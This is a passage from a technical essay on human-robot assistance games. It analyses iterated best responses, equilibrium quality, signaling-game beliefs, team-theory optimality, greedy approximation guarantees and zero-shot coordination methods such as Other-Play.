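They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if this reduces their immediate reward. They also warn that wrong assumptions about users notoriously expose bugs in software. In the paperclip game, though, a robot that wrongly goes on believing she is a literal human still gives the best reply to each of her choices. A robot that could fine-tune its batch would lose a little reward, because it would act on a mean of 0.75 after two paperclips when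 the correct mean is 0.78.

The theorem shows that such games exist, but not how common they are, how much people would gain by teaching, or whether real people would find the better strategy. To find it in the paperclip game, a person would have to know how the robot responds to each choice, including the one she would not normally make.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of best responses, starting from the literal human, reaches an optimal equilibrium in games where both players can work out an unambiguous match between goals and actions. The paperclip game is not one of these games, because θ has infinitely many possible values and the human has only three choices, but iterated best response still reaches the best pair of strategies.

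### Starting from an inverted code

Suppose the designer instead starts from a person who makes two staples when she wants paperclips and two paperclips when she wants staples. She might think of her items as filling the gap the robot will leave. As before, she makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2.

The robot's best response is to invert the code again. It answers two staples with 90 paperclips, two paperclips with 90 staples, and one of each with 50 of each. The expected total is 68.00, 1 point lower than with the literal human, because when she makes two of the same item, they are now the kind she values less.

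Against this robot, two staples earn 2 + 88θ, two paperclips earn 90 − 88θ, and one of each still earns 51. She therefore makes two staples when θ is above 49/88 (about 0.557), two paperclips when it is below 39/88 (about 0.443), and one of each in between. The robot's replies don't change, so the loop stops. The expected total is

J = 2 × ∫_(49/88)^1 (2 + 88θ) dθ + 51 × 10/88 ≈ 62.49 + 5.80 = 68.28

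This fixed point is worse than the pair of strategies from which the literal human's run started, even though each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. If both players swapped the meanings of paperclips and staples, they would gain about 1 point. If only the robot went back to reading staples as a wish for staples, the total would fall to about 23.9, and if only the human swapped her paperclips and staples, it would fall to about 24.9. Both totals are far worse than if the robot ignored her and always made 50 of each.

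When actions are only messages, as in the earlier tea and coffee example, an inverted code works as well as a direct one. In the paperclip game, her action also produces two items that she wants to varying degrees. This makes the inverted code slightly worse, but a difference of at most 2 points can't outweigh the loss from misreading her when the robot is about to make 90 items.

The value of the starting pair doesn't predict where the loop will end. Consider a human who makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. With the robot's best response, this pair earns 68.11, less than the inverted code earns at its fixed point. But the robot's replies are the same as in the literal human's run, so the human's best response to them raises the pair's value to 69.27. The human's best response depends only on the robot's replies, so two starting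 strategies that lead the robot to the same replies lead to the same result.

### When the robot misreads a mixed batch

The loop that starts from the literal human can also run another way. She makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero under a uniform prior. The robot can therefore give any reply to one of each and still be playing a best response.

Suppose the robot instead takes one of each as a sign that the human wants staples and responds with 90 staples, while its other replies stay the same. One of each is then worth 91 − 90θ to her. Two staples earn 1 − 2θ more than that when θ is below 1/2, and two paperclips earn 182θ − 91 more when θ is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, all three choices earn 46. She never has a reason to make one of each, so the literal strategy is already a best response. The loop stops immediately, and the expected total stays at 69.00.

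Someone with θ = 0.5 would earn 51 if she made one paperclip and one staple and the robot responded with 50 of each. She can't teach it this response by making one of each, because it would make 90 staples and leave her with 46. The robot has no chance to correct its mistake, because nobody makes one of each.

| Starting human strategy | Robot's reply to one of each | She makes one of each when θ is between | J at the start | J at the fixed point |
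|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 50 of each | 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.00 | 69.27 |
| Inverted code | 50 of each | 39/88 and 49/88 | 68.00 | 68.28 |
| Literal | 90 staples | never | 69.00 | 69.00 |

None of the runs lowers J, because each player only ever switches to a strategy that does at least as well against the other's.

The game has other fixed points. There are six ways to pair her three choices with the robot's three batches, and each gives a fixed point once she has chosen her thresholds, so neither player can improve on it alone. The straightforward code earns 69.27 and the fully inverted one earns 68.28. Of the other four, two earn 69.03 and two earn 68.53. In one of the codes that earn 69.03, one paperclip and one staple mean "make staples", two staples mean "make both", and two paperclips mean "make paperclips".

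### Beliefs after an action nobody takes

The two runs that start from the literal human differ only in how the robot replies when she makes one of each. She makes that choice with probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not determine the robot's reply.

Economists know this problem from *signaling games*, in which an informed player acts and an uninformed player responds to what the action reveals. A single round of an assistance game is a signaling game in which both players have the same payoffs. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that the ordinary definition of equilibrium constrains the uninformed player's response only after actions that the informed player takes with positive probability. A stricter definition, *sequential equilibrium*, lets the uninformed player hold any belief after an unused action but requires its response to be a best response to that belief.

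The stricter definition rules out replies that no belief could justify. It rules out none of the robot's three batches in the paperclip game, because each is the best reply under some belief. For example, if the robot believes that one of each comes from someone with θ = 0.2, 90 staples are worth 72 points and 50 of each are worth 50. The pair that earns 69.00 therefore meets the definition. In *Lecture 3* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) says that signaling games often have many equilibria because of this freedom over beliefs.

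Wolitzky also presents the *Intuitive Criterion* of Cho and Kreps, which does rule out the misreading. Under this test, the second player must assume that an unused action came from someone who could gain from it, given the most favorable reply that some belief would justify. In the paperclip game, only someone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 could gain by making one of each. Any belief limited to that range has a mean between 4/9 and 5/9, so the robot's best reply is 50 of each. With that reply, people in the range would start making one of each, so the pair that earns 69.00 fails the test.

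The usual justification for the criterion is that the first player could give a short speech with her unusual action, saying, "I would only do this if I were one of the people who gain from it, so treat me as one." Wolitzky notes an objection, the Stiglitz critique, that if players can make speeches, the speeches should be part of the game. The objection applies here because a person who could talk to the robot would simply tell it what she wanted. The criterion also can't rule out the inverted code, because the people who use that code make all three choices between them, leaving no unused action to reinterpret.

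For a designer running the loop, a simpler remedy is to make the starting human slightly noisy. Suppose the literal human follows the softmax rule with a finite β, so that she makes one of each with some probability whatever θ is:

P(one of each | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(2θ − 1)) + e^(−β(2θ − 1)))

This probability is the same for θ and 1 − θ, so after seeing one of each, the robot's mean for θ is exactly 1/2 and its best reply is to make 50 of each. As β grows, the belief concentrates around θ = 1/2, which is how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot interpret the choice. The robot would give the same reply if it kept its prior after an unused action, because the prior mean is also 1/2. With a lopsided prior, the two rules could give different replies.

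Lazarski and Fernández Fisac exclude some unlikely actions from their analysis. In their block task, a person could place a block far away from the stack, but that would be a very poor move whichever shape she wanted. They note that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence in its model and choose not to act. Excluding unlikely actions makes sense when they look like mistakes under every preference, but it would work poorly in the paperclip game, where people near the middle need the choice that the literal human almost never makes.

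If the designer doesn't specify a reply to an action the human never takes, the software may choose one. When the human never makes one of each, a program that weights each reply's score by the probability of the human's action will give all three replies to that action a score of zero. Many programs break ties by taking the first option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list 90 staples first, so a program that kept their order would stop at 69.00 and correctly report that it had found an equilibrium.

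## When alternating best responses settle, stall or cycle

None of the runs in the paperclip game needed more than two rounds. The loop always stops in a one-round game if the players share one reward, take turns updating, and compute their best responses exactly. The proof is short, and the loop can go wrong if any of these assumptions is dropped.

### Why the loop stops

Let πᴴ₀ be the starting human strategy. In round t, the robot computes πᴿₜ, its best response to πᴴₜ₋₁, and then the human computes πᴴₜ, her best response to πᴿₜ. The loop stops if her old strategy πᴴₜ₋₁ does as well against πᴿₜ as her new strategy πᴴₜ. Let V(πᴿ) be the value of a robot strategy πᴿ when the human plays her best response to it.

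1. The robot's update can't lower J, because the robot could have kept its old strategy. So J(πᴴₜ₋₁, πᴿₜ) ≥ J(πᴴₜ₋₁, πᴿₜ₋₁). The right-hand side is V(πᴿₜ₋₁), because πᴴₜ₋₁ was her best response to πᴿₜ₋₁.
2. If the loop continues after round t, her new strategy must earn strictly more than her old one, so V(πᴿₜ) > J(πᴴₜ₋₁, πᴿₜ).
3. Together, these give V(πᴿₜ) > V(πᴿₜ₋₁). V rises in every round after which the loop continues, so no robot strategy can appear in two such rounds.

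With m human actions and k robot actions, the robot has kᵐ deterministic strategies, so the loop stops after at most kᵐ + 1 rounds. It is enough to count deterministic strategies because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the robot always has a deterministic best response, even to a human who randomizes.

The argument doesn't depend on how many strategies the human has, so it works even if θ is continuous and she has infinitely many. In the paperclip game, each player has three actions, so the robot has 3³ = 27 strategies and at most 27 rounds can be followed by another. Symmetry lowers this limit to 15. Swapping paperclips and staples throughout turns each robot strategy into one with the same V, which leaves at most 15 different values of V, and V has to rise each time the loop continues.

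If θ has only N possible values, counting the human's strategies gives a second limit. The same reasoning shows that none of her strategies can recur while the loop continues, so at most mᴺ − 1 rounds can be followed by another. With ten actions for each player and two possible preferences, this limit is 99 rounds, compared with 10¹⁰ from counting the robot's strategies. With ten possible preferences, both limits are about 10¹⁰, so the proof does not guarantee that the loop stops soon.

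The counting argument fails when the robot can choose from a continuous range. Suppose a person and a robot each hold one end of a shelf that they want to hang at a height of 1 meter. If their ends are at heights x and y, they both earn −(x − y)² − (x − 1)² − (y − 1)², so they lose points if the shelf is tilted and for each end that is not at 1 meter. Each player's best response is to set their end halfway between the other's height and 1 meter. If the robot's end starts at 0, the person moves hers to 1/2, the robot moves to 3/4, she moves to 7/8, and so on. J rises with every move, but neither end ever reaches 1 meter.

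### Potential games

This argument has a more general form in *potential games*, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996. In these games, a single function of all the players' strategies, called the potential, tracks everyone's incentives. In the strictest version, whenever one player alone changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as the potential. Each time a player improves their own payoff this way, the potential rises, so in a finite game the improvements must eventually stop.

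An assistance game is a simple example, because J is both players' payoff and the potential. The players' payoffs don't have to be identical, though. Suppose teaching takes effort that only the human counts, so her payoff is J minus the effort and the robot's is J. Then J minus the effort is a potential for both of them, because the robot's choices don't affect her effort, and the loop still stops. If the players want conflicting things, there may be no potential, and even alternating best responses can cycle.

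Finite potential games always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) studies when exact or approximate equilibria exist if some players have infinitely many strategies. If the shared reward J has an upper limit, an approximate equilibrium exists because some pair of strategies comes within ε of J's least upper bound, and neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from it.

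### Person-by-person optimality

Economists and control theorists study the same kind of problem in *team theory*, where decision-makers share an objective but not all of their information. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, credit Jacob Marschak with introducing the theory's basic elements and Roy Radner with its foundational results. They call a solution *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve it by changing strategy alone, and note that this is a Nash equilibrium. A fixed point of the loop is therefore person-by-person optimal, and an optimal pair is *team-optimal*.

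The difference between person-by-person optimality and team optimality grows with the size of the team. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2018) considers infinitely many decision-makers who share an average cost. No single member can affect the average, so a solution can be person-by-person optimal no matter how poor it is.

In 1962, Radner proved that under certain conditions a person-by-person optimum is also team-optimal. The theorem applies to *static* teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. Sanjari and Yüksel state it for costs. For rewards, the conditions are:

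- The reward is concave and differentiable in the members' actions, whatever the state of the world. Concave means that the reward halfway between two combinations of actions is at least the average of their rewards.
- The expected reward has an upper limit.
- The expected reward stays finite when the members change their strategies slightly.
- The solution is *stationary*: given what each member has observed, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that member's own action is zero.

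A solution that meets these conditions is team-optimal because a differentiable function with zero slope in each member's direction also has zero slope when several members move together, and a concave function can have zero slope only at its maximum. Krainak and coauthors later relaxed the third condition, which had ruled out some applications.

The shelf problem meets all the conditions, so the players' strategies converge to the optimum. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* explains that when the reward is also quadratic and all the random quantities are Gaussian, some optimal strategies are linear functions of what each member observes. It also notes that John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved the general team problem NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

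The theorem requires the reward to be smooth as well as concave. Suppose two people lift a table, each raising one end by up to 1 meter. They earn the sum of the two heights minus twice the difference between them. This reward is concave, but it has a sharp ridge where the heights are equal. With both ends on the floor, someone who lifts one end alone by 10 centimeters gains 0.1 for height and loses 0.2 for tilt. So neither person lifts, even though they would earn 2 if both lifted their ends by a meter.

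### Why signaling choices fail Radner's conditions

The block task has no position halfway between "side" and "top", so the reward has no slope with respect to her action. Letting the players randomize creates intermediate choices but doesn't make the problem concave.

Take the person who signals for tea or coffee by moving left or right. Let p be the probability that she uses the code in which left means tea, and q the probability that the robot reads her signal by that code. Otherwise each uses the reverse code. If the right drink earns 1 point and the wrong one earns 0, then

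J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

J is 1 when both players always use the same code. Halfway between the two perfect agreements, at p = q = 1/2, J is 1/2, so J is not concave. That midpoint is also an equilibrium, because when one player picks a code by tossing a coin, the pair ends up with the right drink half the time whatever the other player does. J's slope there is zero in both p and q, even though J is only half its maximum.

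Assistance games also break the requirement that the team be static, because the robot observes the human's action. This matters even when the actions are continuous and the reward is smooth. In a counterexample by Hans Witsenhausen, one player sees a random number y and chooses a number u. A second player sees u with some noise added and tries to guess it. Both want to minimize k²(y − u)² plus the squared error of the guess, where the constant k sets how heavily changing y is penalized. The first player can therefore accept a larger penalty to make u easier to guess. The function they minimize is convex in the two actions and all the random numbers are Gaussian, but Yüksel and Saldi show that the team problem is not convex.

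Witsenhausen showed that the game can always be rewritten as a static team when the observations come from a countable set, as they do when the human has a finite number of actions. In the block task, the robot would see "side" or "top" according to a coin toss, and the players would earn double the usual reward if the toss matched the human's real action and nothing otherwise. Every pair of strategies would have the same J as before. But Yüksel and Saldi prove that a dynamic team problem is convex only if its static version is, so rewriting the game can't bring it within reach of Radner's theorem.

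### Ties

In the poorer equilibrium of the block task, the robot plays the opposite of what it sees. All four of the human's strategies then earn 1.5 points on average, so each is a best response.

Suppose a program keeps switching her between "always side" and "always top". The robot's strategy is a best response to both, so it never changes, and J stays at 1.5. If the program stops only when her strategy stops changing, it will run forever. Keeping a player's current strategy unless another is strictly better prevents this, and the convergence proof uses the same stopping rule.

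Because the rule always keeps her current strategy in a tie, the program never finds the better pair. One of the four tied strategies, side for the wide shape and top for the tall one, belongs to that pair. If the program picked it, the robot's next update would raise J to 2. Breaking the tie at random would find this strategy in four attempts on average.

A designer can get both benefits by checking the tied strategies before stopping the loop. The program computes the robot's best response to each tied strategy and continues from any pair that raises J. If there are too many ties to check, it can try a random sample. The loop must still end, because each restart begins with a higher J than the last.

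### Updating at the same time

The convergence proof assumes that one player's strategy stays fixed while the other player updates. Suppose the human uses left to mean tea, but the robot reads left as coffee. If both update at once, each computes a best response to the other's previous strategy, so they can keep failing to coordinate.

| Round | She uses left to mean | The robot reads left as | J |
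|---|---|---|---|
| Start | tea | coffee | 0 |
| 1 | coffee | tea | 0 |
| 2 | tea | coffee | 0 |
| 3 | coffee | tea | 0 |

They swap codes forever, and she never gets the drink she wants. Each change would have raised J from 0 to 1 if the other player had not changed too. With alternating updates, the robot adopts her code on its first move, J becomes 1, and neither player has a reason to change again.

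Simultaneous updating amounts to two separate alternating runs. Her starting strategy determines the robot's strategy in round 1, which determines hers in round 2, and so on. The robot's starting strategy begins the other run. In this example, one run settles on "left means tea" and the other on "left means coffee". Each code works perfectly when both players use it, but the two strategies in use in any round come from different runs, so they don't match. A designer who has saved all the strategies can fix this by pairing her strategy from one round with the robot's from the round before, since hers is a best response to it.

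A designer who wants to save time by running both players' calculations in parallel can have each player skip its update with probability 1/2 in every round. In the drinks example, the players agree as soon as exactly one of them changes, which takes two rounds on average.

### Approximate best responses

The proof also requires each update to be at least as good as keeping the old strategy, and an approximate best response may not meet this requirement. Suppose a guest loves nuts with probability 0.9 and is allergic to them with probability 0.1, and she orders cake the same way in either case. A plain cake is worth 8 points to her either way. A nut cake is worth 10 if she loves nuts and −50 if she is allergic, an average of 4. If a robot that serves plain cake updates by acting on her most probable preference, it will switch to nut cake and lower J from 8 to 4.

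The rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to generate instructive demonstrations only approximates the human's best response, so there is a similar risk that a demonstration that scores better under the rule has a lower J. Noisy responses are also inexact, and the proof doesn't cover them.

A designer can guard against such losses by computing J before and after each update and accepting the update only if J rises by at least some amount δ. This also limits how many updates the loop can accept. For example, if J starts at 1.5 and can't exceed 2, and δ is 0.1, the loop can accept at most five. The limit doesn't depend on the number of strategies, so it also holds for continuous actions. When the loop stops, neither player can gain as much as δ + ε by changing strategy alone, provided each approximate response comes within ε of the best one.

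When J is estimated from random draws of θ, the designer should compare the old and new strategies on the same draws. In the paperclip game, the human's best response to the robot raises J by only 0.27. With 100 separate draws for each strategy, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8, so chance could easily hide the gain. With the same 100 draws for both, the standard error falls to about 0.09.

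### A checklist for running the loop

In each round, the designer should log:

- both strategies in full, including the robot's replies to actions that the human never takes;
- J after the robot's update and again after the human's (with exact best responses, a fall in J means that the program has a bug);
- the probability of each human action, which shows where the robot's replies have no effect on J;
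- the number of tied best responses.

To break ties, the program should:

- keep the current strategy whenever it is among the best;
- treat values as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance, because rounding errors can make a tie look like an improvement;
- use a fixed order when the current strategy is not among the best, so that another run gives the same result;
- choose replies to unused actions by a stated rule, such as the best reply to a slightly noisy human.

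When the loop stops, these tests show whether it has reached a true fixed point and whether the result depends on an arbitrary choice:

1. Compute the robot's best response to the final human strategy again from scratch. Compare its J with the final J, since two different strategies may do equally well.
2. Do the same for the human, under every θ and including the actions she never takes. If θ is a single continuous number and the reward is linear in it, solve for the thresholds where her best action changes, because a grid of test values can miss a narrow range between two thresholds.
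3. Change the robot's reply to each unused action and see whether she would start taking it. The pair may be a true fixed point that survives only because of a reply nobody chose deliberately.
4. Run the program on a game small enough to list every pair of strategies, such as the 16 pairs in the block task, and check that it stops only at pairs that the list confirms as equilibria.

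## Judging a fixed point and finding a better one

A run can pass every test on this checklist and still stop at a poor equilibrium, so a designer also needs to know how bad a fixed point can be and how good the best pair could be.

### Messages that mean nothing

Suppose a person wants one of N things, all equally likely, and can send the robot one of N messages. The robot then hands her one of the things, and the players earn 1 point if it is the one she wants. The message itself doesn't affect the score. If they share a code with a different message for each thing, they always earn the point.

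Now suppose she picks her messages at random and the robot always hands over the same thing. Her messages carry no information, so the robot can only guess, and any guess is right with probability 1/N. The robot ignores her messages, so she gains nothing by choosing them more carefully. The two strategies are best responses to each other, but they earn only 1/N of the optimum. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. No fixed point of this game is worse, because the robot can always earn 1/N by guessing.

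There are also fixed points worth 2/N, 3/N and so on. With ten things to choose from, the robot might only ever hand over four of them. Someone who wants one of the other six gets nothing no matter which message she sends, so she has no reason to stop sending the same message as someone who wants one of the four. The robot has no reason to change its reply to that message, because the sender is equally likely to want either thing.

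These equilibria persist because of ties. When the robot ignores the human, all of her strategies earn the same payoff, including the perfect codes. A program that checks tied strategies before it stops will therefore escape babbling equilibria.

### Why ordinary actions still reveal something

Babbling is an equilibrium because the human doesn't care which message she sends to a robot that ignores her. But she usually does care which action she takes. If the robot in the paperclip game always makes 50 of each item, she still prefers to make two of whichever item she values more. She isn't trying to tell the robot anything, but it can learn from her choice which item she values more and do better by using that information, so this pair of strategies is not a fixed point. The expected total is 51.50 while the robot ignores her. The robot's best response to her strategy is the first step of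 the earlier run that starts from the literal human and ends at 69.27.

Even a tiny reward can have this effect. In the tea and coffee example, suppose the person gets an extra 0.01 points for moving left when she wants tea and for moving right when she wants coffee. If the robot ignores her, she moves left for tea and right for coffee, and the robot's next best response is to give her the drink that matches her move, which is always the one she wants. The extra reward removes the babbling equilibrium, but the inverted code, in which right means tea and left means coffee, is still an equilibrium. If she switched while the robot kept using that code, she would gain 0.01 points but get the wrong drink, which would lose her far more.

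Her actions can still be uninformative if the robot's replies cancel out the differences between them. This happens in the poorer equilibrium of the block task, where the finished shape is the same wherever she puts her block. Her actions also reveal nothing about her preferences when the same action is best under all of them.

A designer can judge a fixed point by comparing its value J with two benchmarks. The first is the value of the best robot strategy that ignores the human, which is 51.50 in the paperclip game. A fixed point worth less than this is not worth using. The second is the full-information value, which a robot could achieve if it knew what the human wanted. The best fixed point of the paperclip game almost reaches this value, but in other games even the best fixed point can fall far short. For example, if a person can send only one of three messages to request one of ten equally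 likely things, the robot can choose the right one at most 3 times in 10, rather than every time.

### Building the robot's strategy one reply at a time

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found a way to search for good pairs directly. They let the human always play her best response, so that only the robot's strategy remains to choose. They then treat that strategy as a set S of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the robot's reply to it. Someone with preference θ picks the pair in S that is best for her, so the value of the set is

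V(S) = Σ P₀(θ) · max over (aᴴ, aᴿ) in S of r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

with V = 0 for the empty set. The set may contain only one reply to each human action. If each player has ten actions, there are 10¹⁰ robot strategies but only 100 pairs to build them from.

V is *submodular*, which means that a pair adds less value to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. A new pair helps someone only if it beats the best pair she already has, and her best pair is likely to be better in a larger set. This pattern holds for each θ, so it also holds for the average.

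For example, suppose a person puts potatoes, noodles or rice on the kitchen counter, and the robot makes either a soup or a baked dish from them. She wants soup, gratin or rice pudding, with equal probability. The players earn these points:

| Ingredient and reply | She wants soup | She wants gratin | She wants rice pudding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potatoes, soup | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Potatoes, bake | 0 | 9 | 0 |
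| Noodles, soup | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Noodles, bake | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Rice, soup | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rice, bake | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A *greedy* program starts with the empty set and keeps adding the pair that raises V the most, skipping ingredients that already have a reply:

1. Potato soup adds 10/3 = 3.33 points on average, more than any other pair, so the robot will answer potatoes with soup.
2. Noodle soup would have added 3 points at the start, but it now adds nothing, because anyone who wants soup is better off with potato soup. Baked rice adds 2 points and baked noodles add 1, so the program chooses baked rice.
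3. Only noodles still lack a reply. Baking them adds 1 point.

The resulting strategy is worth 6.33 points. The best strategy is to bake the potatoes and make soup from the noodles. It is worth 8 points, because the much better gratin more than makes up for the one point lost on the soup. The greedy strategy and the human's best response to it are a fixed point, so running the loop from there doesn't help. Changing just one of the two replies would lower V to 5.33 or less.

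Marshall Fisher, George Nemhauser and Laurence Wolsey proved in 1978 that a greedy choice under this kind of constraint earns at least half the optimum, provided that no reward is negative and adding a pair never lowers the value. The proof for assistance games is short. When the program chose a reply to potatoes, it took the one that added the most value, so the optimal strategy's reply would have added no more. By submodularity, that optimal reply would add no more to the finished set than it would have added at that step. The same is true of every ingredient, so adding all the optimal replies to the finished set would at most double its value. The enlarged set contains the optimal strategy, so the optimum is at most twice the greedy value.

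Exact best responses never lower J, so if a designer starts the loop from the greedy strategy, the final J will be at least as high as that strategy's. This is not guaranteed from an arbitrary start, as the babbling equilibrium shows.

### A better guarantee, and its limit

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues raise the guaranteed fraction from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. They prove this for algorithms that learn over many rounds, but the main idea also works for a single round with a known prior:

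1. Let the robot divide each reply into fractions. For example, it might answer potatoes with 0.6 of a soup and 0.4 of a baked dish. The fractions for each human action add up to 1.
2. Score the fractions as if each person could collect up to one whole reply in total, starting with the pairs she likes best and combining pieces from different human actions. Find the fractions with the highest average score. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.
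3. For each human action, draw one whole reply at random, using the fractions as probabilities.

The highest score in step 2 is at least the value of the best real strategy, because whole replies are a special case of fractions. Take a person with some θ, and let s be the sum of the fractions on the k pairs she likes best. The draws for different human actions are independent, so the probability that none of these pairs is in the final strategy is at most e⁻ˢ. At least one of them is therefore available with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˢ, which is at least (1 − 1/e) · min(s, 1). Step 2 counted min(s, 1) for these pairs. This holds for every k, so her expected reward is at least (1 − 1/e) times her score.

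The highest score is also a useful upper limit on what any pair of strategies can earn. In the kitchen example, this limit is 8, below the full-information value of 8.33. In this example, Step 2 puts all the weight on whole replies, so it finds the optimal strategy and proves it is optimal.

The guarantee is weak in some games. It applies only to rewards of zero or more, so a designer has to add a constant to the rewards if some are negative. A larger constant makes any strategy look closer to the optimum. In the paperclip game, a guarantee of 63 percent of the optimum is useless because a robot that ignores the person already earns 74 percent.

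No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every assistance game unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this using the *maximum coverage* problem, which is to choose k sets from a collection so that they contain as many elements as possible in total. Suppose a person wants to hear one of many songs, the robot can play one of many playlists, and her remote control has k buttons. The players earn 1 point if the playlist includes her song. The robot's strategy assigns a playlist to each button, and she presses a button whose playlist has her song, if there is one. If all songs are equally likely, J is the fraction of songs on the k chosen playlists, so finding the best pair of strategies means solving the coverage problem.

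Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the optimum above 1 − 1/e is NP-hard for that problem. He proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover every element from collections in which no k sets cover more than slightly over 1 − 1/e of the elements, however small the excess. An algorithm with a better guarantee could distinguish them, because in a collection of the first kind it would find a strategy worth more than any strategy in the second kind.

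To prove the result for learning algorithms, suppose a fast learner could approach a larger fraction of the optimum over many rounds. A program could run it on randomly drawn songs, compute the exact value of every strategy pair it tried, and answer "yes" if any pair exceeded the limit for the second kind of collection. If some k playlists covered every song, at least one pair would probably exceed that limit. If no k playlists covered more than the limit, no pair could exceed it. The program would therefore be a fast randomized test that sometimes misses a "yes" but never gives a false one. Problems with such a test form the class RP, and a test for this problem would imply that RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

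These results concern the worst case, and some instances are easy. If there are as many buttons as songs and every song is on some playlist, each song can have its own button and the problem is trivial. If the person has three actions and the robot has ten replies, the robot has only 1,000 strategies, which a program can check one by one.

### What the human's knowledge makes easier

An older result shows what makes the 63 percent guarantee possible. In *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, Chu and Halpern (2001) study two players who share a payoff and each move once after a move by chance. Both players make private observations, and neither sees the other's action. Chu and Halpern prove that deciding whether some pair of strategies earns at least a given amount is NP-complete.

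Their proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each of which lists three conditions such as "x is true" or "y is false". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values meets at least one condition in every clause. Chance picks a clause and one of its conditions. The first player sees only the variable in that condition and chooses true or false for it. The second player sees only the clause and picks one of its three conditions. The players earn 3 points if the second player picks the same condition as chance and the first player's answer meets it. The second player matches chance a third of the time, so the players can average at most 1 point. They average 1 only if the first player's answers satisfy the formula.

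Chu and Halpern add that essentially the same argument makes it NP-complete to get within a fixed fraction of the optimum. This is consistent with the 63 percent guarantee because their games can include a constraint that assistance games lack. The first player must give the same answer about a variable in every clause where it appears, without knowing which clause chance picked. In an assistance game, the human sees everything that chance decides, so once the robot's strategy is fixed, she can choose the best action for each θ separately. This makes V submodular.

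### Reaching the same equilibrium as the partner

A designer who has found an optimal pair of strategies controls only the robot's strategy. The kitchen robot earns 8 points only if the person knows that noodles mean soup and potatoes mean gratin. Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium players will settle on the *equilibrium selection problem*. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general solution that doesn't depend on how the players' options are labeled. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues consider that solution infeasible to compute for large games. More practical methods differ in what they assume about the partner.

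**Many random starts.** The designer runs the loop from many random human strategies and keeps the result with the highest J. This can take a long time when actions are only messages. Suppose there are ten things and ten messages, and the robot answers each unused message with something it already hands over for another message. The loop then never brings a new message into use, so the final J depends only on how many different messages the starting strategy uses. A random strategy uses about 6.5 of the ten on average, and only about one in 2,800 uses all ten, which leads to a perfect code. The robot would do much better if it answered each unused message with something it doesn't already hand over, because the human would start using that message at her next update.

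A designer who uses random starts assumes that the partner will adopt whatever human strategy the program finds. This is reasonable if the designer programs both players or can teach the person the code. Without prior agreement, two designers who each find a perfect code for ten things will almost certainly find different ones.

Starting iterated best response from the literal human assumes that the person's ordinary behavior is predictable and that she and the robot reason from it in the same way. In the paperclip game, this method leads to the straightforward code without prior agreement. It fails when her actions have no value of their own. A literal human then picks messages at random, and if the robot gives every message the same reply, the iteration stops at the babbling equilibrium.

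**Focal points.** The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a friend in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. Many places would work equally well, but people can coordinate by choosing one that stands out. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that focal points usually come from labels whose meaning the players already share, not from the abstract structure of the problem. The reward function of the tea and coffee game doesn't favor either code, but if the tea is on the left-hand shelf, most people would probably expect left to mean tea. A designer can start the loop from a human who follows the obvious code, and the loop will keep it. This assumes that the robot's designer and the user find the same code obvious, which is less likely if they have different backgrounds.

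**Other-Play** is a method Hu and colleagues designed for partners who share no labels. In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn the lever's reward only if both choose it. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained by *self-play*, meaning with a copy of itself, settles on one of the nine better levers. An independently trained partner is equally likely to have settled on any of the nine, so two such programs earn 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one they can identify without labels.

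Other-Play finds that lever by training each player against randomly relabeled versions of its partner:

maximize the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabelings φ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and each φ swaps labels without changing the rules or rewards. In the tea and coffee game, every left-right code earns only 1/2 under this test. If the person could instead put the tea or coffee into the machine herself, for a penalty of 0.1 points, the robot could brew nothing else. That would earn 0.9 however the players label their actions, and Other-Play would select it.

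Iterated best response doesn't find the tenth lever when it starts from random play. Against someone who chooses levers at random, each of the nine better levers earns 0.1 on average and the tenth earns 0.09, so the first best response is one of the nine. Hu and colleagues tried methods based on a few steps of such reasoning, and also tried training a population of programs. None of these methods produced programs that coordinated well with independently trained partners.

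"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" tested its method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and communicate through a limited number of hints. Programs trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with programs from separate training runs. In one pair, one program used a color hint to mean "discard your first card" and the other took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play, which treated the five colors as interchangeable, raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32 and scored 23.93 with training partners. Adding a training task about which cards were playable raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 22.07, while the same task without Other-Play gave 17.65.

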